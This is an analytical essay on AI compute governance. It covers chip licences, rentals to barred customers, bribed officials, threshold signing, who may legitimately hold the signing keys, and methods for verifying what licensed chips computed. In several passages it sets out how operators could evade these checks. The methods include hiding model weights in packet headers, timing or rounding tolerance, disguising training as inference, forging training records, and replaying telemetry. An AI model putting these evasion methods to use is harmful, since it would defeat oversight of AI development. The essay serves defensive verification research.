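At a US Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips and about sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and promised to keep investigating. Nobody has publicly settled whether it was.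 Even if Huang described his belief accurately, his statement does not establish where the chips went. An issuer could likewise sign a licence because it honestly believed a false application.

### Chips that someone else rents

An application can be true when the owner submits it and out of date a month later. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 chips obtains its licences honestly, then rents 3,000 of the chips to a company that the government would have refused. The chips don't move, because jobs reach them over a network, and their licences are still valid. The licence has no field for the customer, and adding one would achieve little because the chip has no independent way to check who is paying for a job.

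The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power addresses this gap by placing duties on people. Its threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance", the regulator's measure of a chip's speed, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, calls this notably low because an earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

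A change of customer can require new permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to a restricted company. The rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary. Legally, the change counts as a transfer of the chips, even though they stay in the same rack. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even to a holder of the chips who had no part in the original export.

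The evidence is mostly about customers. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who its customers are and who ultimately owns them. According to WilmerHale, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a violation if a data centre abroad will not or cannot supply enough information. An issuer of compute licences could adopt a similar presumption and stop renewing them until the operator supplied the information.

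Customer records are not always enough to determine whether an operator needs a licence, though. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content to users, so the answer may depend on what the renter computed. Petrie suggests that later versions of the security blocks might permit only approved workloads or particular models, but a barred company could still rent the chips for an approved job.

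### A bribed or frightened official

Even if everything in the application is true, an official may approve a forbidden training run because she has been bribed or someone has threatened her family. The chips then receive ordinary licences. Checking the register exposed the stolen key, but it would not reveal the bribe or threat, because the approval was properly recorded.

One corrupt decision can produce many signatures. With Petrie's example licence, the 10,000 chips need about 540,000 licences a year, so no official will consider each one separately. For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie proposes an alternative in which the issuer immediately signs requests from approved chips. Software would repeat the original approval with an authentic signature each time.

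Investigators would look for signs of corruption, such as unexplained payments or an official who approves applications that colleagues reject. A second reviewer, chosen at random after the application arrives, makes bribery harder because the briber cannot know in advance whom to pay. Coercion leaves less evidence, and often only the victim can report it. Licensing offices can give staff a safe way to do so, and can suspend the affected licences during the investigation.

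Nuclear weapons have presented the same problem since the 1960s, when the United States began fitting them with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. They protect against thieves and against soldiers acting without orders. They cannot check whether the order behind the code is lawful, so if a president gave an unlawful order and passed on the correct codes, the weapon would arm.

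Missile launch crews also use codes to authenticate orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for that job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. His question was about legitimacy, which the codes could not establish. Under US military law, officers are expected to refuse a clearly unlawful order, so a person may still intervene between the order and the launch. When software signs licences automatically, nobody can refuse after the first approval.

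### Lawful and arbitrary

Suppose two companies submit identical applications, and an official approves one and rejects the other because she dislikes its founder. Some legal systems would forbid this, but others give ministers so much freedom in matters of national security that no court would interfere. In those systems, the approved company's chips run on a lawful permission that nobody can justify to the rejected company. Raz held that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people under them, and an official's dislike of a founder is not such a reason.

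The inspector cannot find this defect by examining valid licences, because the victim doesn't have one. She would also need the rejected applications and the reasons for each decision, so that she could compare similar cases.

US officials already have wide discretion over chip exports. The law lets the Commerce Department allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to the rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the government would receive a 25 per cent fee in exchange. A fee raises money but does not make a chip less dangerous. It is only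 a price if officials have first decided on separate grounds that the sale is safe, but if they approve the sale because of the fee, the buyer has purchased a permission that the security rules would otherwise have denied. Outsiders can tell which happened only if officials record their reasons.

It can also be unclear whether a decision is lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. It then supported a bill to give it power over such services. WilmerHale notes that the bill has not passed and doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies,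 and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments contestable. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice could hardly have known that it was breaking the law.

It can also be unclear who made the decision. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. There may be nothing improper in that, but if one agency signs what others decide, an inspector has to look beyond the name on the licence to find out whether an entitled body granted the permission.

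### Sharing the signature

Several issuers can share control, so that a chip accepts a licence only if enough of them have signed it. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators, as a defence against stolen keys. Foster's version requires signatures from any four of six countries.

Suppose there are three issuers and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing its key to a thief during the year, independently of the others. If a chip needs only one particular issuer's signature, the chance that a thief can forge a licence is 5 per cent. If it needs any two of the three, the thief must obtain at least two keys:

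3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 per cent.

If it needs all three, the chance is 0.05³, or about 0.01 per cent.

The drawback is that honest owners depend on more issuers. Suppose each issuer also has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when an owner needs a licence, because of a power cut, a strike or a political dispute. If all three must sign, the owner has a 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent, chance of being unable to get a licence. The table includes Foster's four-of-six rule under the same assumptions.

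| Signatures needed | Thief can forge a licence | Issuers cannot grant one |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer only | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Four of six | 0.009% | 0.2% |

Requiring four of six signatures does better than requiring three of three in both columns. These figures depend heavily on the issuers' failures being independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that every issuer has bought modules with the same exploitable flaw, the risk of forgery is at least 1 per cent, however many signatures the chip requires.

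Shared signing may also help against bribery, since the briber has to corrupt several offices. It helps much less against a false application, because all the issuers may read the same lie and sign in good faith. Suppose each of three issuers makes its own enquiries and has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the lie. If all three must sign, one discovery blocks the licence, and the chance of at least one discovery is 49 per cent. If any two signatures suffice, at least two issuers must discover the lie to block the licence, and the chance drops to 10 per cent. The two-of-three rule would then stop fewer false applications than a single issuer would, unless an issuer that discovers the lie tells the others.

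Even honest and well-informed issuers can agree on something they have no right to impose. Three governments might decide to license only their own companies. Every licence would have three genuine signatures, but the excluded companies would have had no say in the decision. Those companies would have no reason to accept it just because three governments with the same interest agreed.

### Objections from a chipmaker and a buyer's government

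Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) rejects building backdoors or kill switches into chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes it to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says they create single points of failure. As a precedent, he cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argues that the existence of government access damaged users' trust.

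Reber mainly objects to a control that can disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. A compute licence is different because the buyer would know about it and nobody needs to send the chip a command. His warning about single points of failure still applies to the signing key. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup could itself be stolen, though shared signing reduces what a thief gains from any one of them. Reber also lists MRI scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that use Nvidia's processors, which is a good argument for limiting any licence to large data-centre chips.

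Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides that you shouldn't be driving. His objection is as much about authority as security. Most people would resent a dealer with that power, yet accept that a court may take away a dangerous driver's licence. The court acts under a published law and hears the driver, and its decision can be overturned. A compute licence could resemble the dealer's control or the court's, depending on who issues it and under what rules.

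Nvidia has since changed its position. Reber had defended software features as optional and under the user's control, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that non-American cloud companies specialising in AI chips will have to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies where the chips are but does not switch them off.

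The Chinese government has objected from the buyer's side. On 31 July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold in China, and demanded explanations and supporting proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials were discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government work.

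None of this is evidence that the H20 contains such a switch, and Nvidia denies that it does. But a licensing scheme under American control would openly give the United States the power the regulator suspected. Even if the regulator inspected the design, tested the circuits and found no hidden function, its objection would still apply, because a foreign government would decide each week whether Chinese data centres could operate.

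### Who could hold the key

A national regulator has the strongest claim to legitimacy over chips in its own country, because it can act under a statute, it has investigators, and courts can review its decisions. Its claim is much weaker abroad. A company in Malaysia cannot vote for the legislature that oversees BIS, and BIS's duty is to American interests, which may include keeping foreign competitors behind. On Buchanan's account, an institution must protect the basic rights of everyone under its power, and a national agency has little incentive to protect foreigners' rights.

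A treaty body could give those countries a voice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models, and relies on legal rules to make a global pause legitimate. It also proposes that regulators be able to revise computing thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act without the full approval of Parliament. This is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it moves decisions further from the people they affect. Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), argued that the consent of states is not enough, partly because many governments do not represent their people. They wanted such institutions to avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, keep to their own stated purposes and publish enough for outsiders to criticise them.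 A treaty body might meet those standards, but none exists for AI chips, and its members could paralyse it by withholding staff or money.

A group of states, as in Foster's plan, would be quicker to set up, and its members could prevent one another from abusing the key. Their control of parts of the chip supply chain would enable them to impose licences but would not by itself give them the right to do so. Countries outside the group would live under its decisions much as they would under a single regulator's. The group could reduce that problem by admitting new members on published conditions and letting outside applicants appeal.

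The chipmaker has practical advantages because it knows the device IDs and already runs servers that deliver software to customers. But Petrie thinks it should probably not decide who gets a licence, because it has a conflict of interest. It might, for example, approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. He would let it distribute licences that a regulator had approved. Huang seems content with a limited role. Global Times quotes him telling senators that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. But a company can acquire regulatory power without asking for it. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures for its compulsory location software, or penalties for customers that fail to comply.

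### Evidence that a permission was legitimate

The inspector should first ask for the issuer's legal mandate. A useful statute would name the body that decides, list the grounds on which it may refuse and specify which chips it covers. If the statute granted only a general power to protect national security, she could not tell whether a decision fell within the mandate.

Officials should also record their reasons for each decision when they make it, not after someone complains. Some of these records will contain secrets about weapons or intelligence sources, so the issuer could publish the general criteria and show the full file only to a reviewer with security clearance. That reviewer could compare refusals with approvals and notice, say, that applicants who employed a former minister always succeeded.

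Companies need a quick way to appeal a refused licence. If each licence lasts 6.8 days, a refusal could stop a data centre within a week, while a court might take months to hear the case. A company that won after six months could already be bankrupt. The law could require temporary licences during an appeal, but those would also keep a dangerous project running. One compromise is to continue the old allowance by default but let the issuer ask a judge for an immediate stop if it has evidence of urgent danger.

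Auditors can compare the signatures made by the security modules with the decisions in the register. If the modules produced 540,000 signatures in a year and the register accounts for only 536,000, someone used the key 4,000 times without a recorded decision. Comparing totals won't expose a false application, so the auditors must also visit sites. If 1 per cent of a large set of approved applications are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If site visits detect only half of the false applications in the sample, the auditors need a sample of about 600 for the same chance of detecting one. A foreign government is unlikely to rely on these audits unless it can choose some of the auditors and the auditors can examine refusals as well as licences.

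## Proving which work the licensed chips did

Suppose the auditors find that the licences for the 10,000 chips are legitimate and that every chip stayed within its allowance. The chips ran for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the month's work was

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer could use this for one large training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. The chips could have trained a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so they could instead have spent the month handling about 50 trillion tokens for a chatbot's customers. In either case, each chip would be on its fifth licence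 of the kind in Petrie's example, and the issuer's register would be identical.

### Writing a purpose into the licence

The issuer could add a field that reads "inference only" and sign it with the rest of the licence. But the issuer signs before the work begins, so the field only records a promise about how the chips will be used. That promise has some legal value, but only once someone discovers that the operator has trained a model. The operator has then broken a written condition, and a court need not decide what the licence implied.

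To enforce the condition, a chip would need a way to recognise the work. Nvidia tried this in February 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards it made for gamers. Miners earn coins by repeating a set calculation. New cards checked for signs of the Ethereum calculation and cut its speed by about half. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites the limit as a precedent for using signed firmware to control what a chip does. The precedent is not encouraging, because Nvidia acknowledged in March 2021 that one of its software releases had lifted the limit by mistake, and by May 2022 miners could run most of the restricted cards at full speed.

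Nvidia's task of recognising Ethereum mining was also easier than recognising AI training, because all miners had to perform the same published calculation or the rest of the network would reject their results. Developers can write training programs in many ways, and each training step begins with the same calculation as inference before working backwards through the model to adjust the weights. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell training from unrelated jobs such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips from his scheme until somebody finds one.

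Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that an inspector could classify work from outside measurements when a state is trying to mislead them. They prefer to make large training runs impractical by restricting the cables between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, the group's text would need roughly one megabyte per second. To train a large model together, many such groups would have to exchange corrections to its weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange would be about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. That would take more than two days over a link of one megabyte per second, and a training run has thousands of steps.

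This would work without anyone looking at the operator's code. But it would not show what a group of 128 chips did on its own, and researchers keep finding ways to train across slow connections with less communication.

### What an inspector has to verify

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector has to establish three things about the chips she already knows about. These are that the declared work happened, that the declaration leaves out nothing large, and that the declared work was allowed. The first two make up the workload claim. The third is separate because an operator may openly declare a forbidden training run.

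The inspector could check for entries missing from the log by measuring the site's power use or by compute accounting, which compares all the verified work with what the chips could have done.

Verification is harder because a developer's weights, data and code are its most valuable secrets, and it would be especially reluctant to show them to a rival government's inspector. A usable method has to let the inspector learn whether the record is true and very little else.

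### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors could check training runs by repeating them, but repeating every run in full would take as much computing power as all the developers have together. Shavit therefore proposed repeating only a sample. He adapted "proof of learning", a method that other researchers had designed to settle disputes over who owns a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then worked out and tested more of the details in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Together, the two papers suggest the following procedure.

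1. While training, the developer keeps a transcript. It contains the training data in the order of use, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals.
2. The developer gives the inspector a hash of each item. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the file from it. The developer has now committed to one version of events without revealing it.
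3. The inspector picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The developer loads the data and checkpoints for those segments into a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
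6. The inspector learns whether the segments passed.

Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false. A random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment, and the cluster repeats only 6 per cent of the training to check it. The method is less likely to detect smaller falsifications. If only one segment is false, the same sample has a 6 per cent chance of including it.

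#### What counts as a match

Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same training segment usually end with slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant figures, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds numbers on thousands of circuits in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Each training step builds on the last, so the differences grow.

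Choi and colleagues therefore accept an approximate match. They measure how far the repeated result lies from the recorded checkpoint and divide by how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance from the starting point to each end point.

If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and finished 0.2 apart, the error is 2 per cent. The inspector has to choose a tolerance. If it is too tight, honest developers fail, and if it is too loose, a developer can hide small changes within it.

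*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a stricter check that allows no difference between the two runs. An auditor repeats the entire run, and the auditor and developer each combine the hashes of their checkpoints into a single top-level hash. If these differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint on which the two sides disagree, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one. Ordinary rounding differences would make this check fail every time, even for an honest developer, so the paper explores ways to prevent them.

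Choi and colleagues tested their check on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments and secretly added data to one segment, either 50 per cent more of the same kind of text or 5 per cent more data in the form of computer code. Repeating the segment exposed both additions, because the results differed by more than honest repetitions did. This is evidence that rounding differences need not hide cheating, but the month's work in the 10,000-chip example is about 1.5 million times as large as this training run.

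#### Faithfulness and uniqueness

A record is *faithful* if the declared work produces the recorded results. It is *unique* if, in practice, nobody could have produced a faithful record without doing the declared work. Rerunning segments of the declared work tests whether the record is faithful, but may provide no evidence about whether it is unique.

In a simple example from Shavit, a developer trains a model in secret, then declares its weights to be the random starting point of a run that has not begun. The record of that run has no training steps yet, so there is no false step in it to find.

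Choi and colleagues prevent this by not letting the developer freely choose the initial weights. A hash of the training data and one small number that the developer may pick determine both the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes a single character in the data, both change completely. The developer also can't invent data that would push the weights towards a chosen result, because it can't know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given item.

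A second test uses the fact that language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on similar text they have never seen. The advantage is largest at the checkpoint straight after the text and then fades. An inspector can look for this pattern in every segment using 1 per cent of the data, which takes an estimated 1.3 per cent of the original training computation, or about nine hours on the 10,000 chips. The test is good at catching joins, where a developer attaches the beginning of an innocent run to the end of a forbidden one. Checking a small random sample of segments would probably miss the one false segment, but the weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no trace of the data listed before it.

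The inspector can't test for undeclared data, because she doesn't have the text. She has to repeat the segment instead, and she could miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The defence based on data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own training material by attempting tasks, because data can't be put in order before it exists. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

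#### The version for inference and other work

Baker and colleagues extend the method beyond training. An inspector can recompute a random sample of a chatbot's answers or a short stretch of a physics simulation. Baker and colleagues also list many more constraints that a record should satisfy. For example, a model's performance should improve with training at roughly the rate that earlier models' performance did, and its intermediate values should be reproducible as well as its final output.

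In the 10,000-chip example, an operator who spent the month on a forbidden training run would want to declare 50 trillion tokens of inference instead, and would need answers that an inspector could reproduce. He might list the same questions and answers many times, or declare a model whose answers a much smaller model could predict with little compute. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicates and demanding the intermediate values, which the smaller model would not produce.

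The training program could also be fake. It might copy finished weights from a file labelled as data, and an inspector who reran it would get the same weights. The proposed remedy is to accept only programs with the standard structure of training, in which each change to the weights comes from the model's measured errors. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the whole approach relies on rules of thumb, and that nobody knows which combination of constraints would rule out every forgery.

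#### Tying the record to the chips

If every check passes, the inspector has good evidence that somebody did the declared calculation, but she does not yet know that the licensed chips did it. The operator could have rented other machines for that work and left his own free.

Shavit proposes that the firmware on each chip take snapshots. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, it hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores the hash where the owner can't change it. An inspector later examines a random selection of chips and asks for a transcript that accounts for each hash. If all 10,000 chips spent 30 days on one run, each chip would have a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one snapshot from it. Someone trying to avoid detection would use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 314 chips if they work at peak speed for a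 year. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would then have to examine about 76 of the 10,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching one that took part.

The inspector and the developer also both have to trust the cluster that repeats the work. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply and guard the cluster's chips while the developer controls everything that leaves the room, so that the weights and data stay secret except for the few bits that report the result. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Researchers have tested repeating the work only on small models.

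### Hardware that signs a record of its work

An inspector could avoid most of the repetition if the hardware produced a signed record of what it had done. Baker and colleagues call this a workload certificate. It might record that a model with a certain hash came from code and data with certain other hashes. The certificate is a form of attestation that covers the job as well as the device.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose producing such records by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record them and sign statements about them. The processors on thousands of chips could combine their records, so the inspector might receive a signed statement that a model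 took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train, without learning the exact number or anything about the data. In principle, the processors could even sign a statement that no run on these chips has ever exceeded the threshold.

If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the signing key, so the owner can no longer produce signed statements. A stricter version would also destroy the AI chip.

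The guarantee processor handles numbers and instructions, so its software still has to work out what they are for. In the scheme Baker and colleagues sketch, the operator first declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The software then checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. This is easier than what Nvidia attempted with mining, because the operator has to supply a detailed description and the software only has to find a contradiction. But an operator could disguise a model's weights as ordinary output, and Baker and colleagues say that reliably checking for such tricks is an unsolved problem.

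Operators might also withhold an inconvenient certificate. A counter on the chip that rises with every certificate would reveal the omission, because a number would be missing. Another remedy is to tie the compute licence to reporting, so that the chip sends in its certificates regularly and loses much of its function unless it receives confirmation. Renewal would then depend on an account of past work, which is a better basis than a promise about future work. Petrie and colleagues suggest a narrower use, in which operators need a licence only for jobs with particular technical properties, such as those above a computing threshold. The processor would measure these properties, and an ordinary chatbot might not need a licence.

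This route requires at least as much trust in the designers, the factory and the secrecy of keys as a licence check does. Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design that any government can examine and a supply chain that all parties can monitor. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security hardware behind this kind of signature, sometimes on small budgets. The advantages are that the developer keeps almost everything secret and the inspector gets the closest view of the computation.

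Parts of the system already exist. Several chipmakers sell or have announced confidential computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. An open-source program also issues a limited kind of workload certificate. The sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor was still only a proposal in 2025, and Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

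### Recording the traffic in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a recording device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, because a secret training run is worth much less if the finished model can't be taken out.

The device hashes the contents of all traffic and sends the inspector only the timestamped hashes, while the operator stores the contents. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. A cluster there runs the declared model on the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

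An operator might try to smuggle a model out without falsifying the contents of any message. Network messages travel in packets, and the operator could hide data in the header fields that a sender may fill in freely, or in the length of the gaps between packets. The device blocks both methods by overwriting those fields with random numbers and releasing packets on a fixed schedule.

If one side chose those random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. So each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The device then combines the two into a result that neither side could control, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they agree. If the operator picks 0110 and the inspector picks 1010, the result is 1100.

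The design's main advantage is that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Passive glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that nobody has altered them. Both still have to trust the site's physical security, because an extra cable, a hidden radio or an employee with a disk would bypass the device.

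The largest remaining leak is the chatbot's answers. A cluster that repeats the inference has to tolerate small rounding differences, and an operator can hide information within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 10,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is two megabits per second. At that rate, an operator could send out a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, in about nine days. This is a worst case, in which all the chips are answering questions and the operator controls every answer.

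Exact repetition would close the leak, and it is more realistic for inference than for training. Inference can already give bit-for-bit identical results when the same group of questions is processed together on the same hardware and software. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that achieves this in a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record exactly how the chips processed each group of questions.

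Even with no leak, the recorder would show only that the traffic came from declared work. The 10,000 chips could still train a forbidden model that never leaves the site. Its owner could query it there and send out a one-word answer. This restriction would severely limit a company that wants to sell access to the model, but it might not matter to a military laboratory.

Recorders between the chips inside the data centre would reveal more, since they would capture the training itself, but they would also have to handle far more data. Baker and colleagues calculate that the traffic at one recording point could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the recorders would have to keep only samples. Matching those samples to the declared program is another unsolved problem.

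Nobody had built the device for the outside cables when Cankaya and colleagues published their design. They had simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, but a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other groups' equipment already rewrites packet headers at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

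## Detecting undeclared training from power and electrical current

A hidden training run still uses electricity, which an inspector can measure by putting a meter on the supply cable of one chip or a whole data centre, without opening any of the operator's files. Several studies published between June and November 2026 tested what such measurements can reveal. One examined how much hidden work the energy could have powered, and the others examined whether the pattern of power use over time looks like training.

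### How much work the energy could hide

The simplest check is to compare the energy used with the log of declared work. An inspector could divide the total energy by the energy per operation and subtract the declared operations to find any undeclared ones, but only if every operation used the same amount of energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, and found in its main test that operations used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about a 25-fold range. Most of the difference comes from the number format, since longer numbers need more circuitry. The values matter too, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

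Even if the inspector can confirm that the declared work ran in the 16-bit format the operator named, each operation may have cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The operator can run the declared work cheaply and spend the saving on hidden work, and the total will match an honest run at the expensive end. The limit is

hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

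An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If declared work keeps it 42 per cent busy, it does 131 trillion per second, and an uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation adds up to 143 watts. The chip's idle power is uncertain by another 41 watts, which brings the total to 184 watts. Hidden operations in a simpler 8-bit format use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them per second, or 1.16 times the chip's maximum 16-bit rate. They would just fit into the 58 per cent of the time when the chip is otherwise idle, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

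This is a worst case, in which every uncertainty favours the cheat. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs, one honest and one with hidden work, that used the same total energy. They hid 41% of the chip's capacity this way, so an energy total by itself is weak evidence.

Other evidence can tighten the limit. Re-executing the declared work to measure its energy lowers the worst case to 0.34, but only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for finding it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the figure stays near 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, also requires assuming that the hidden work resembles the AI calculations that were measured and that the chip never cools down. If that fraction held for 10,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, they could still perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year, nearly twice the month's work in the earlier example.

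### The rhythm of training

An energy total does not show how power draw varies over time. In a large training run, the chips calculate at high power, then their power draw falls by about 30 per cent while they exchange corrections to the model's weights and wait for the slowest chip to catch up. Thousands of chips repeat this cycle together roughly once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Inference usually lacks this pattern because a chatbot's requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps changing which ones it processes together.

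A chip training alone doesn't wait to exchange data with other chips, but its current still changes during each training step. The step ends with the chip updating the weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the arithmetic circuits do less work and the current dips briefly. In inference, the chip doesn't update the weights. It reads a prompt, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, and then generates the answer token by token, which depends more on memory.

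### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips already report their power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 chip-hours. The runs used nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, with at most eight chips at once. The jobs included training and inference with language and image models, scientific simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

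The detector is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees trained on labelled examples, whose combined outputs classify a stretch of readings as training or not. It classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows correctly, catching 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the others. It was also at least 99 per cent accurate on a type of chip missing from its examples, as long as the examples covered the other eight types. All nine types were Nvidia's, so the result may not carry over to chips from AMD, Huawei or Google.

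Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both attacker and defender for five rounds, inventing disguises for training and teaching the detector to recognise them. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. It was less reliable against unfamiliar disguises, and detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the last round, when the attacker had studied the detector's inner workings. The most successful disguise mixed small updates to a few of a model's weights into a large amount of inference. Disguises that spread the training over several chips were detected at least 99.6 per cent of the time, which is encouraging because a large training run needs many chips.

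These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company can collect them from its own machines, where a tenant cannot alter them. But an operator who owns the machines could send the inspector readings recorded during permitted work, and a better detector would not solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that in this case the method would need secure hardware to protect the readings.

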